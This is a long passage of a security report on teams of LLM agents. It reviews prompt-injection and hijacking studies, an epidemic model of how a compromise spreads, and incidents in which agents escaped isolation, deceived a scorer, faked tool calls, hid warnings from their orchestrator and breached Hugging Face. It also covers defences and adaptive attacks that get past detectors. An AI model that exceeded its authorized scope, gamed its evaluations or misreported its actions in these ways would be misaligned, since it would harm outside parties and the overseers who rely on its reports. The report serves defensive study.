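| Model | Refused the user's direct request | Carried out the direct request | Ran the code after a web attack | Ran the code after a file attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 0% | 58–90% | 8–97% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 6% | 43–100% | 0–70% |
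| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 37% | 14–88% | 0–97% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 41% | 2–60% | 0–20% |

GPT-4o never carried out the direct request but ran the code in most of the web attacks. Gemini 1.5 Flash never refused the direct request, yet it was usually the hardest of the four models to hijack. Whether a model refused its user was therefore a poor guide to how it would behave when the same action seemed to be part of a harmless task.

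The paper's headline figure is that a malicious web page succeeded 45% to 64% of the time, averaged over models. This range is probably too low, because the paper seems to have swapped AutoGen's averages for web pages and local files. AutoGen's model-by-model results for web pages average 67%, 70% and 77%, but the paper gives exactly these averages for local files, and gives the local file averages for web pages. With the labels corrected, the range for web pages is about 49% to 77%.

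In CrewAI, attacks succeeded more often when the orchestrator was a stronger model. Triedman and colleagues tested attacks that tried to run malicious code or steal data, with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in different roles. Averaged over the tests, the attacks succeeded 47% of the time with GPT-4o as orchestrator and 28% with GPT-4o-mini. They suggest that the stronger model more reliably completes long sequences of actions, including an attacker's.

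One agent's refusal sometimes failed to stop the team. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the agent that reads files wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognized the danger and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning them. The orchestrator then told it to run the code. One AutoGen team was attacked by accident when, after describing a harmless file as requested, it explored the rest of the folder, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it.

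Triedman and colleagues also tried three prompt injections from earlier research, which succeeded in at most 1% of runs. They conclude that hijacking a team's control flow is a different kind of attack. By the definition above, it is still prompt injection, aimed at the messages that coordinate the team. The comparison shows only that three older wordings rarely worked. The study didn't test a single agent with the same tools, so it can't show how much of the weakness comes from working in a team. It also used old models, and current ones may behave differently.

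### The same model as reader and executor

Lupinacci and colleagues compared lone agents with a team. They tested 18 models in three setups, using attacks meant to install malware on a test machine.

| Setup | Models that installed the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| The attacker gives the instruction to a lone agent | 17 of 18 |
| A lone agent finds the instruction in a document | 15 of 18 |
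| One agent finds it in a document and can ask a second agent to run commands | 18 of 18 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 resisted the document attack when working alone but failed in the two-agent setup. In both document setups, every system still answered the user's question correctly, so the user would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

These figures count a model as vulnerable if the attack succeeded in a single run, with six versions of the malicious prompt tried up to three times each. If the attack worked on a model only 10% of the time, that model would have an 85% chance of being counted as vulnerable after 18 runs. Success rates for the most effective prompts are more informative. The best prompt against lone agents that read documents had a success rate of 77.8%, which corresponds to 14 of the 18 models, and the best one against the two-agent team had a rate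 of 100%. The difference between 15 and 18 vulnerable models could be chance (p = 0.25 by a sign test).

Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the difference to trust between agents, but their experiment doesn't isolate trust. The second agent's job was to execute the instructions it received. It also got only the command, without the surrounding text meant to make the first agent obey, which might have looked suspicious. A human who sent the same command alone to the same agent might have succeeded just as often. A direct test of trust would need to keep the command and the job description the same and change only the stated sender.

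In a further test, the researchers replaced general command-line access with a tool meant only for checking network connections, and tried GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models still ran the attacker's command as lone agents, but none did in the team, because the second agent needed only the network address from the message and ignored the rest. With a more flexible tool that could also start other programs, the attack succeeded against all three in the team as well.

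### Newer models and pressure from other agents

In two tests from 2026, agents that seemed to be peers put newer models under pressure. The first was an internal hackathon that AE Studio ran after OpenAI's agents cooperated to break into the company Hugging Face in July. According to TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, each coding agent had to repair a faulty pricing service while keeping a secret key private. The 24 other agents on a forum had the solution, but they demanded the key first and required the newcomer to run a setup script.

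| Condition | Disclosed the token | Ran the untrusted script |
|---|---|---|
| Forum with 24 other agents, 181 trials | 15% | 24% |
| Ordinary help forum | 2% | 0% |
| Forum with other agents, but the task didn't mention it, 49 runs | 3 runs (6%) | 5 runs (10%) |

The last row comes from HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*. In that version, 80% of the agents found and opened the forum without being told about it, and 59% signed up. AE Studio also told some agents that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of those, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of the agents that were not threatened with replacement.

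The overall rates depend heavily on which models took part. Most of the leaks came from two of the nine, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, which are cheap open models. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every demand in 50 trials. If those trials are among the 181, the other models disclosed the token about 21% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part, and its provider's content filters cut its trials short. Google's filters did the same to Gemini 3.8 Flash's trials.

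The cause of the difference from the control is less clear. Neither press account gives the number of control trials or says whether the ordinary forum also demanded the token. If it didn't, the comparison shows that agents will trade a secret for help, but not that 24 agents exert more pressure than one website with the same demand. The forum's agents were also third parties, so the test is less relevant to reports from an orchestrator's own subagents.

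The agents' later disclosures are more relevant to a hierarchy. Only 8 of the 43 agents that gave away the token volunteered this to the user, though all 43 admitted it when asked. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 volunteered it and 109 admitted it when asked. These totals must include trials beyond the main 181, in which 15% and 24% come to about 27 and 43 cases. An orchestrator that relied on what such agents volunteered would miss most of the breaches, while asking them directly would reveal nearly all of them.

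The second test suggests that agents don't simply do what their peers urge. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes an experiment at the security company Check Point in which an agent running one frontier model needed a file from a forbidden folder to finish its report. The agent could read messages that the researchers had written as if from ten teammates. It opened the folder in 33% of runs when nobody urged it to, but in only 9% to 17% when teammates did, for example by insisting that the ban was over or asking it to return a favour.

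Watching teammates change their position had the opposite effect. In a separate series of runs, the agent broke the rule 44% of the time when no teammate reversed its position and 98% of the time when eight did. The agent never cited a teammate as a reason in more than 400 violations, so a monitor that looked for peer influence in its explanations would have found none. Check Point sells security products and tested only one model, in a scenario it had adjusted so that the agent would break the rule about half the time. Still, the contrast is large and suggests that an explicit request from a peer can make an agent more cautious, while the peer's example makes it less cautious.

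### How far a compromise spreads

An attack spreads if a compromised agent passes the attacker's instruction on to others. Let c be the share of compromised agents in a large group. A standard model of epidemics gives

dc/dt = βc(1 − c) − γc

Here β is the rate at which a compromised agent would compromise others if none of its contacts were already compromised. The factor (1 − c) is included because contact with an already compromised agent has no effect. Compromised agents return to normal at the recovery rate γ, for instance because the harness clears their contexts, and can then be compromised again.

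Take β = 0.6 and γ = 0.2 per round of messages. With 10% of agents compromised, the attack gains 5.4% of the group per round (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9) and loses 2%, so it grows. With 80% compromised, it gains 9.6% and loses 16%, so it shrinks. The gains and losses balance at

c = 1 − γ/β = 67%

If γ is greater than β, recovery outpaces infection at every level and the attack dies out.

*Agent Smith* (2024) reports a simulation with up to a million agents, all running LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images and text. The agents chatted in random pairs. After the researchers put one specially made image into the memory of one randomly chosen agent, the compromise spread exponentially to almost all the others without further action by the attacker. This corresponds to a γ close to zero in the equation. With γ = 0 and β = 0.6, the compromise would spread from one agent to half of a group of 1,000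 in about 12 rounds and to half of a group of a million in about 23, so a thousandfold increase in size only doubles the time.

Prompts can also copy themselves from one agent to another. Triedman and colleagues cite a study by Lee and Tiwari (2024) in which self-replicating prompts led teams of agents running GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time.

In a fixed hierarchy, agents don't meet at random. Consider a team of ten. If every agent can message every other, each has nine contacts, so β = 0.6 means a rate of about 0.067 per link. Now suppose that one agent is the orchestrator and the other nine exchange messages only with it. Let u be the rate at which a compromised subagent compromises the orchestrator, and d the rate at which a compromised orchestrator compromises each subagent. To get from one subagent to another, the attack has to go up one link and down another.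 With the same γ for every agent, a small outbreak grows only if

9ud > γ²

If u and d are both 0.067, the left side and γ² both equal 0.04. The attack that would have settled at 67% in the fully connected team does not take hold in the hierarchy.

This protection depends on u and d being equally small, but d is likely to be larger because subagents are meant to follow the orchestrator's briefs. If d is 0.6 and u is still 0.067, the left side is 0.36, nine times the threshold. The builder would then have to reduce u to about 0.007 to stop the growth, so subagents' reports to the orchestrator are the most important place to block an attack.

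The equations describe averages, and a team of ten agents can differ greatly from them. In a single job, either the orchestrator rejects the instruction and the attack stays with one subagent, or it accepts the instruction and can send it to all nine. The share c counts every agent equally, although an orchestrator with credentials can do more damage than nine subagents that can only read. When the harness discards subagents after each job, this has the same effect as a quick recovery, but a new subagent can pick up the instruction again from shared memory.

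The results from Check Point point to another limitation. If an agent becomes more likely to break a rule as more of its teammates do, β rises with c instead of staying constant, and an outbreak that starts slowly can speed up. The agent also broke the rule in 44% of runs before any teammate had reversed its position, so this kind of spread can start without an attacker.

### A hierarchy or one agent with the same permissions

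A lone agent that reads web pages and has the user's credentials faces a single test, which is whether it obeys the instruction on the page. Let p be the probability that it does. In a hierarchy where only the orchestrator has the credentials, the instruction must get into a subagent's report, with probability q, and the orchestrator must then act on it, with probability r. The hierarchy is less exposed to that page if

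qr < p

Suppose a lone agent obeys an instruction planted in a page 20% of the time, and half of a subagent's reports include that instruction. The hierarchy is safer only if the orchestrator acts on fewer than 40% of those reports. Summarizing lowers the share of reports that include the instruction, because the subagent may leave it out. But it can also make the orchestrator more likely to act on the instruction when a report does include it, because it arrives as a teammate's finding, without the details that made the page look suspicious.

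Lupinacci and colleagues' results show that working in a team can make a model either safer or less safe. With free access to the command line, three models that were safe alone failed in a team. With the narrow network tool, three models that failed alone were safe in a team. The second result came from only three models, but the mechanism is easy to understand. Unlike an agent whose job is to run whatever it receives, an agent that needs only a network address from a message can ignore everything else in it.

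A hierarchy also gives an attacker more chances. If ten subagents each read a different hostile page, and each has a 5% chance of acting on the page's instructions, at least one attack succeeds about 40% of the time. A lone agent that read the same ten pages would face the same number of attempts, but people use teams partly because they can read more. The orchestrator may also try another agent after one refuses, as it did in Triedman and colleagues' tests.

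The comparison so far assumes that agents reading untrusted pages have fewer permissions than the orchestrator. Builders often don't set up teams this way, for example when they keep Claude Code's default tools for a custom subagent. If the subagent has the tools the attacker needs, an instruction on a web page can succeed as soon as the subagent reads it. If it fails there, it can still succeed at the orchestrator if the subagent passes it on.

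## Coordinated agents in real incidents, 2025–2026

In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people organized AI agents and chose the targets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents that were each supposed to work alone, but they found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### A campaign run by people

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attacks on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a few succeeded. Anthropic calls the group behind the attacks GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it.

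The group built a harness around Claude Code. Human operators chose the targets, and Claude split each attack into small technical tasks for subagents. The operators pretended to be a security firm doing legitimate tests, and a subagent given only one task had little evidence that this was false. The operators intervened at four to six decision points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to attacking it.

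Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but this figure does not measure how much each part mattered. An operator who spends ten minutes choosing a target and approving an attack may affect the outcome more than thousands of automated requests do.

The Claude agents often overstated their findings and sometimes invented them. They claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators therefore had to check the results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully automated attacks.

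Security researchers criticized Anthropic for publishing so little evidence. The report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that other defenders can look for in their own systems. Anthropic has good reason not to name the victims, but it could have published such traces without naming them. The broad outline of its account is plausible, since a planner had already directed specialist hacking agents in laboratory tests of HPTSA, but the only evidence for how much of the attack was automated is Anthropic's own statement.

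### How OpenAI's agents found each other

The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack began in May 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report. During a training run, an agent needed a file that it couldn't reach. It asked for the file in a note it left in Artifactory, a store of software packages that many of OpenAI's sandboxed agents shared. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for the store, so they could do this without breaking in.

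On June 27, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory, and OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. The company switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages, and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents were communicating through the new copy within a day.

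The main independent account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. The resumed evaluations used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found the main message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

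Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw couldn't be used to reach the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting the flaw. They didn't submit these flags, because they believed that a second check of their transcripts would disqualify them. They therefore spent days trying to deceive the scorer, although OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no second check and the scorer would have accepted the flags.

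The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose data, and hundreds of others stopped their own projects to join. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 production workers, gained administrator-level access to one computing cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one compromised worker to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

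Defenders were only partly responsible for ending the attack. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified them as its own five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

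### How firm the findings are

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers found no sign that Sol lied to them but couldn't rule it out, and some of their findings depend on its analysis more than others.

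| Finding | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70,000 messages and files | A copy of the main board | Agents also used other channels, which probably carried a small share of the traffic |
| About 1,200 participants, 700 of them in the attack | About 1,300 transcripts, matched to messages on the board | Most transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity |
| Most attackers mainly wanted information about the scorer | Sol's reading of 100 transcripts | The researchers didn't check the classifications in detail |
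| No agent tried to alert a human | Sol's search of all the transcripts | The search could have missed cases |
| About 7% of transcripts contain tool calls that the agent faked | Sol's search, with examples that the researchers examined | The search missed some known cases, and subtle fakes would be hard to find |

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers say that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text.

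The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Sol classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the 100 agents, and solutions or other agents' transcripts as the main motive for about 30%. But 97 agents showed some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or transcripts, so most were interested in both, and the ranking depends on how the model interpreted ambiguous reasoning. The motive matters because learning to deceive the scorer could invalidate the whole test, rather than the single item affected by a stolen answer.

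In the transcripts, agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether the attack was ethical. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the agents might not have seen their work as cheating. One agent refused to take part, but most continued, reasoning that the task was impossible, that their peers were doing the same or that the results would help the group. None of this suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face.

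### What researchers found afterwards

Reports in September showed the same kind of behaviour on the public web. In a passage that Willison quotes, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board, and that OpenAI had known for weeks. Independent researchers then searched for the odd names and repeated phrases the agents used. By September 10, they had traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). One was a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki, which agents edited nearly 30 times from May to July to pass each other useful links (Fortune, 2026).

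According to *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026), the non-profit Transluce linked three more hacking campaigns to AI agents. In one campaign, agents that had to answer questions about Australia couldn't find the data in public sources, so they broke into a government health statistics website and downloaded unpublished figures. The Australian prime minister said the agents didn't access patient data. OpenAI confirmed that its agents' activity had involved several Australian government websites. Transluce also attributes a second campaign, against the statistics service Data USA, to OpenAI's agents. It is unclear whose agents attacked the third target, a library at the University of New Mexico.

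These attributions vary in strength. OpenAI's confirmation is good evidence, but names and phrases are weaker evidence, because another company's agents might adopt similar habits. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

In November, Fetterman (2026) analysed the public traces in *The Great Escape*, written for the security group Cisco Talos. He describes the activity as fully traceable through public records. This can apply only to what the agents did on the public web, because the main board for the Hugging Face attack was inside OpenAI's network. He also dates the start of the activity to June, but the chemistry wiki and OpenAI's report show activity in May. Fetterman adds that criminals and spies have begun to use purpose-built agent frameworks in real intrusions. These frameworks rely less on public websites, so defenders will see fewer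 public traces.

### How hierarchical each case was

GTG-1002's system was a hierarchy as this report has used the term. One level divided the attack into tasks, subagents carried them out, and people at the top could redirect or stop the work.

The Hugging Face attack began as a decentralized network. Any agent could write to the board, and nobody had designed an orchestration policy. Partial hierarchies then developed. The agent that founded the main board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer divided the work on the scorer into several projects and sent hundreds of assignments, and some recipients delegated parts of theirs. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer.

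But the coordinator sent only about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. Agents could also ignore assignments. Of the 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour, only 25 mentioned an assignment or the division of labour as a reason. The rest seem to have read the board and chosen their own part of the work.

The agents invented rules for working together, with mixed results. One wanted to email a real person to ask for access to a dataset, asked the other agents for consent, and dropped the idea when one of them vetoed it as social engineering. Another announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody replied. Vetoes depended on someone happening to read the messages in time, whereas a designed orchestrator would normally settle such questions itself.

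### What the incidents show about capability

Neither case shows how much more the team achieved than a single agent could have. Anthropic didn't compare GTG-1002's harness with a single copy of Claude, and nobody reran the July evaluation without the board on the same budget.

Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Their claim is most convincing for experiments that a lone agent couldn't do at all. For example, an agent shuts down when it submits its answer, so it can't see how that answer is scored. Agents on the board arranged for information about the scoring to reach agents that were still running. Some also persuaded others with little budget left to risk their own tasks for the group. Still, the agents never found a general way to deceive the scorer, and the researchers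 say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

The evidence is less clear for the break-in itself. OpenAI says one instance of the research model was responsible for the main chain of steps that compromised Hugging Face. That instance may have needed little help, or it may have relied on credentials and ideas from the board.

An example with invented numbers shows why sharing could matter so much. Suppose an attack needs three separate discoveries, and each of 700 agents gets one try at each discovery, with a 0.5% chance of success. If the agents work in isolation, the chance that at least one of them makes all three discoveries is about 0.009%. If they share discoveries, the chance that the group makes any given discovery is 97%, and the chance that it makes all three is 91%. A single agent with 700 times the budget could also try each step 700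 times and keep notes, so the advantage comes from combining many attempts and doesn't necessarily require many agents.

Working in parallel also saves time. Fetterman quotes an example from Noam Brown of OpenAI where four agents finish a job in half the time for twice the cost. Speed helps an attacker even when a single agent could eventually do the same work, because defenders have less time to respond.

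### Ordinary security failures or a new kind of risk

In August, Cisco Talos observed that how people interpret agents escaping their sandboxes will shape their long-term response. One interpretation is that the Hugging Face attack was a failure of ordinary security. OpenAI gave many workloads the same credentials, let them write to a shared store and resumed testing before its leaders understood why the message board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings the company missed. Some Hugging Face users had left their credentials where anyone could find them. For decades, engineers have known how to prevent such failures, and OpenAI writes that standard measures such as least privilege and network segmentation are as vital as ever.

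The same report calls the incident the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorization. On this view, the agents' behaviour was new, since nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, recruit each other or fake records of their actions. Fetterman also calls it a new kind of event, because nobody intended an intrusion. In Deutscher's article on the later incidents, Adrian Culley of the security company SafeBreach says the agents treated an access restriction as an obstacle rather than a boundary.

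Fixing any of several security weaknesses might have prevented the break-in. Those weaknesses explain how the agents got out, but not why over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined an attack that many recognized as out of scope. OpenAI's account of training partly explains why they joined. The company had rewarded models for working together through an official tool, and some then learned to collaborate through unofficial channels, a habit that stronger security wouldn't remove. Over one training run, the rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind became much more common.

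This behavior may depend heavily on the harness, though. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. If this holds up, customers face a much smaller risk than the July incident suggests. But the figure is OpenAI's own, and the investigation by METR and Redwood didn't cover safeguards.

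The argument for ordinary security is stronger for GTG-1002. Spies have long attacked companies, and the victims needed the same defences as before. If Anthropic's account is right, the difference is that such a campaign now needs few people.

### When test runs aren't isolated

An evaluation that assumes isolated runs is invalid if the runs can communicate. Suppose a model working alone solves a task 5% of the time. A hundred isolated runs would produce about five successes. But there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of the hundred agents solves the task, and if the first to do so posts its solution and the others copy it, the evaluator will record about 100 successes. The evaluator would then wrongly conclude that a single agent almost always solves the task, because the score measures the hundred agents working together.

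Communication can also lower a score. Some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and those runs count as failures even if the agents could have succeeded. Whether communication raises or lowers the score, the usual confidence intervals are too narrow because the runs aren't independent. The evaluator also can't tell which harness or budget produced the result, because each agent's harness included the other agents and drew on their budgets.

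Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's developers estimate 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit with the specified flaw. That would be at least 269 of the 898 tasks, yet only 198 have never been solved. Unless the estimate is too high, models have received credit for about 70 or more tasks that they can't have solved as intended. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so those tasks can't be identified from the score alone.

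Evaluations also have to be isolated from each other. Erasing the first message board in July didn't stop agents from building another, partly because the research model had trained while the first board existed. On July 19, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. A test that starts with material left by earlier agents doesn't measure what the new model can do by itself.

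An evaluator should therefore list every place that one run can write to and another can read, including caches, logs and public websites. A simple check is to plant a unique string in one run and search the other transcripts for it, although this may miss a channel that agents have to build themselves. The evaluator can also repeat a sample of the tasks one at a time, each in a newly built environment, and compare the scores. The transcripts should also be searched for mentions of other agents, which were easy to recognize in the July runs because agents that found the board often reacted with great excitement. If the evaluator finds that runs communicated, the affected scores aren't valid as single-agent results, and the tasks need to be run again.

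## Protecting a deployed team of agents

Keeping runs separate, which makes a test valid, also stops one compromised job from affecting the next in a deployed team. It is one of several ways to limit the damage when an agent reads a hostile page. To do harm, an injected instruction has to enter an agent's context, reach an agent with the necessary permissions and be carried out. To last, it also has to spread to other agents or later jobs. A builder can block an attack at any of these steps.

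### Detectors and protective prompts

The easiest defences to add are meant to stop an attack at the point of entry. A builder can write a prompt that tells the model to ignore instructions in documents, choose a model trained to resist them, or add a detector, a separate classifier that scans text for signs of an attack. These defences don't change the team's structure. They often do well against a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence and adapt to it.

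*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules. In the automated attacks, a program proposed a text, measured how well it worked and used the result to write the next one. More than 500 people also joined an online competition to break defences. The table shows some of the automated results for prompt injection.

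| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
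| MELON | Reruns the job with a different request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded in as few as 1% of cases against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's action as a routine step in the user's task, so a detector had little to flag.

The automated attackers had plenty of computing power and, against the detectors, could see how suspicious each attempt had looked. A real attacker may lack these advantages. But on a selected subset of scenarios, human competitors collectively broke every one, while the automated search broke 69%. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, so a builder can add one as a first filter but should plan for the attacks that get past it.

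### Measures outside the model

The remaining measures limit what happens after a model has accepted a hostile instruction. Each blocks a different part of the attack.

| Measure | What it blocks | Main cost | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (each agent gets only the tools and data its part needs) | Actions by the compromised agent | Setup work, and jobs that stop for lack of a tool | Misuse of the tools the agent does need |
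| Separating agents that read untrusted material from agents that can act | A direct path from a hostile page to an action | An extra handoff | A report that passes the instruction on |
| Structured messages in place of free text | Instructions hidden in reports | Unexpected findings have nowhere to go | False values in valid fields |
| Recorded origin of data | Use of untrusted data in sensitive actions | Tracking every value, and blocking some honest tasks | Misleading data where the rules allow it |
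| Distinct identities and short-lived credentials | Reuse of one agent's access by others | A service that issues and renews credentials | Misuse before a credential expires |
| Limits on spawning and spending | Repeated attempts and runaway costs | Large honest jobs may stop early | An attack that succeeds within the limit |
| Isolation between runs | Spread to later jobs | Loss of useful memory and stored files | A new attack from the same page |
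| Human approval | Irreversible actions | Delay and attention | Approval of a plausible but harmful request |
| Delegation logs | Nothing directly, but they help people find and repair the damage | Storage, and sensitive data in the logs | Harm before anyone reads them |

A builder needs several of these defences. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and concluded that no single kind of defence is robust in every respect, and that stronger protection consistently takes more time and tokens. It also found few benchmarks for attacks on messages between agents, so there is less evidence about teams than about single agents.

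Structured messages can block some attacks, but they also limit what a subagent can report. In the annual-report job, the Birch subagent could return a number, a currency, a year and a page reference instead of a paragraph. The harness would reject anything else, so a sentence telling the orchestrator to send an email would have no field to go in. In Lupinacci and colleagues' tests, a tool that used only a network address from each message likewise stopped all three attacks on the two-agent team. But if Birch has restated its revenue, the subagent can't report this unless the builder planned a field for it. A free-text "notes" field would let the subagent report the restatement, but it would also let an attacker pass instructions to the orchestrator again.

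### Permissions for an orchestrator and four subagents

Suppose a user wants to compare the three companies' public reports with private records of sales to each company, then email the result to two colleagues. The team has an orchestrator and four subagents. If every agent inherits every tool, all five can browse the web, change any of the user's files, run programs and send email, which is much more access than the job requires.

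| Agent | Web | Files | Programs | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | None | None | None | None |
| Web reader | Read any page | None | None | None |
| Analyst | None | Read the sales folder | Run in a sandbox without internet access | None |
| Writer | None | Write to the drafts folder | None | None |
| Mailer | None | Read the drafts folder | None | Send to the two colleagues |

The orchestrator can only start these subagents and exchange messages with them. The harness enforces the rules in the table, so an instruction to a model can't change them. The next table shows what an attacker who has compromised the web reader can do before and after this separation.

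| Harmful action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Email the sales records to the attacker | Yes, directly | No |
| Delete or alter the sales records | Yes, directly | No |
| Run a program with internet access | Yes, directly | No |
| Send sales figures to the attacker's website | Yes, directly | Only if the orchestrator puts them in a brief |
| Put a false revenue figure for Birch in the comparison | Yes | Yes |

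Sales figures can still reach the attacker's website because a request for a web page also sends information. The attacker could write on a page that Birch's site requires the customer's sales total to show the accounts. If the web reader passes this claim to the orchestrator, the orchestrator might get the total from the analyst and include it in a new brief. The web reader would then send the total to the attacker as part of a web address. To prevent this, the harness must either restrict the web reader to approved sites or track private data and keep it out of the web reader's briefs.

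Permissions can't stop the false revenue figure, because the web reader's job is to read pages about Birch and report what they say. A second source would help, unless the attacker controls it too.

The separation also makes a useful task impossible. If Birch's report leaves out a figure, the original team could find the investor-relations address on Birch's website and email a question. The new team can't, because the mailer accepts only the two colleagues' addresses. If the builder allowed any address found on the web, a hostile page could supply one. The team could instead ask the user to approve the address, which would make the task possible again but take some of the user's time.

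### Credentials, limits and isolation

Permissions are hard to enforce if agents share credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in the package store where they set up their message board. If each agent has its own identity, staff can cut one off without stopping the others and can see which one took an action. Expiry dates help with leftover credentials, such as the key material OpenAI's agents used in July to regain administrator access. Neither measure stops an agent from misusing a valid credential during its own job.

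Limits on spawning should apply to the whole job as well as to each agent. If each agent can start ten others, a job with three levels below the orchestrator can grow to 1,111 agents without any agent exceeding its own limit. A cap also limits how many times an attack can be retried. Suppose each subagent has a 5% chance of obeying a harmful brief, and the orchestrator starts a new one after every refusal. The chance that at least one obeys is 64% with a limit of 20 subagents and 14% with a limit of three.

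When runs are isolated, each job starts with fresh contexts, a new sandbox and no files that earlier agents could have altered. Shared memory is the hardest to give up because it lets a team learn from past jobs, but an attacker's text can remain there for weeks before an agent acts on it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites an attack that planted entries in an agent's memory through ordinary queries and succeeded 98.2% of the time. None of the benchmarks Chu surveyed tests attacks that build up across sessions, so a good benchmark score doesn't show that a team's memory is safe. One compromise is to let agents read memory freely but have a person or a separate program check each new entry before it is added.

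### Approvals and logs

Human approval is most useful for actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The person should see the exact recipient, amount or attachment, and where each came from. The harness should supply these details, because an attacker may have influenced the agent's summary. Approvals also have to be rare. If a team of agents asks for 200 a day and each takes 30 seconds, the reviewer spends 100 minutes a day on them, and someone who approves nearly every request will probably start to check less carefully.

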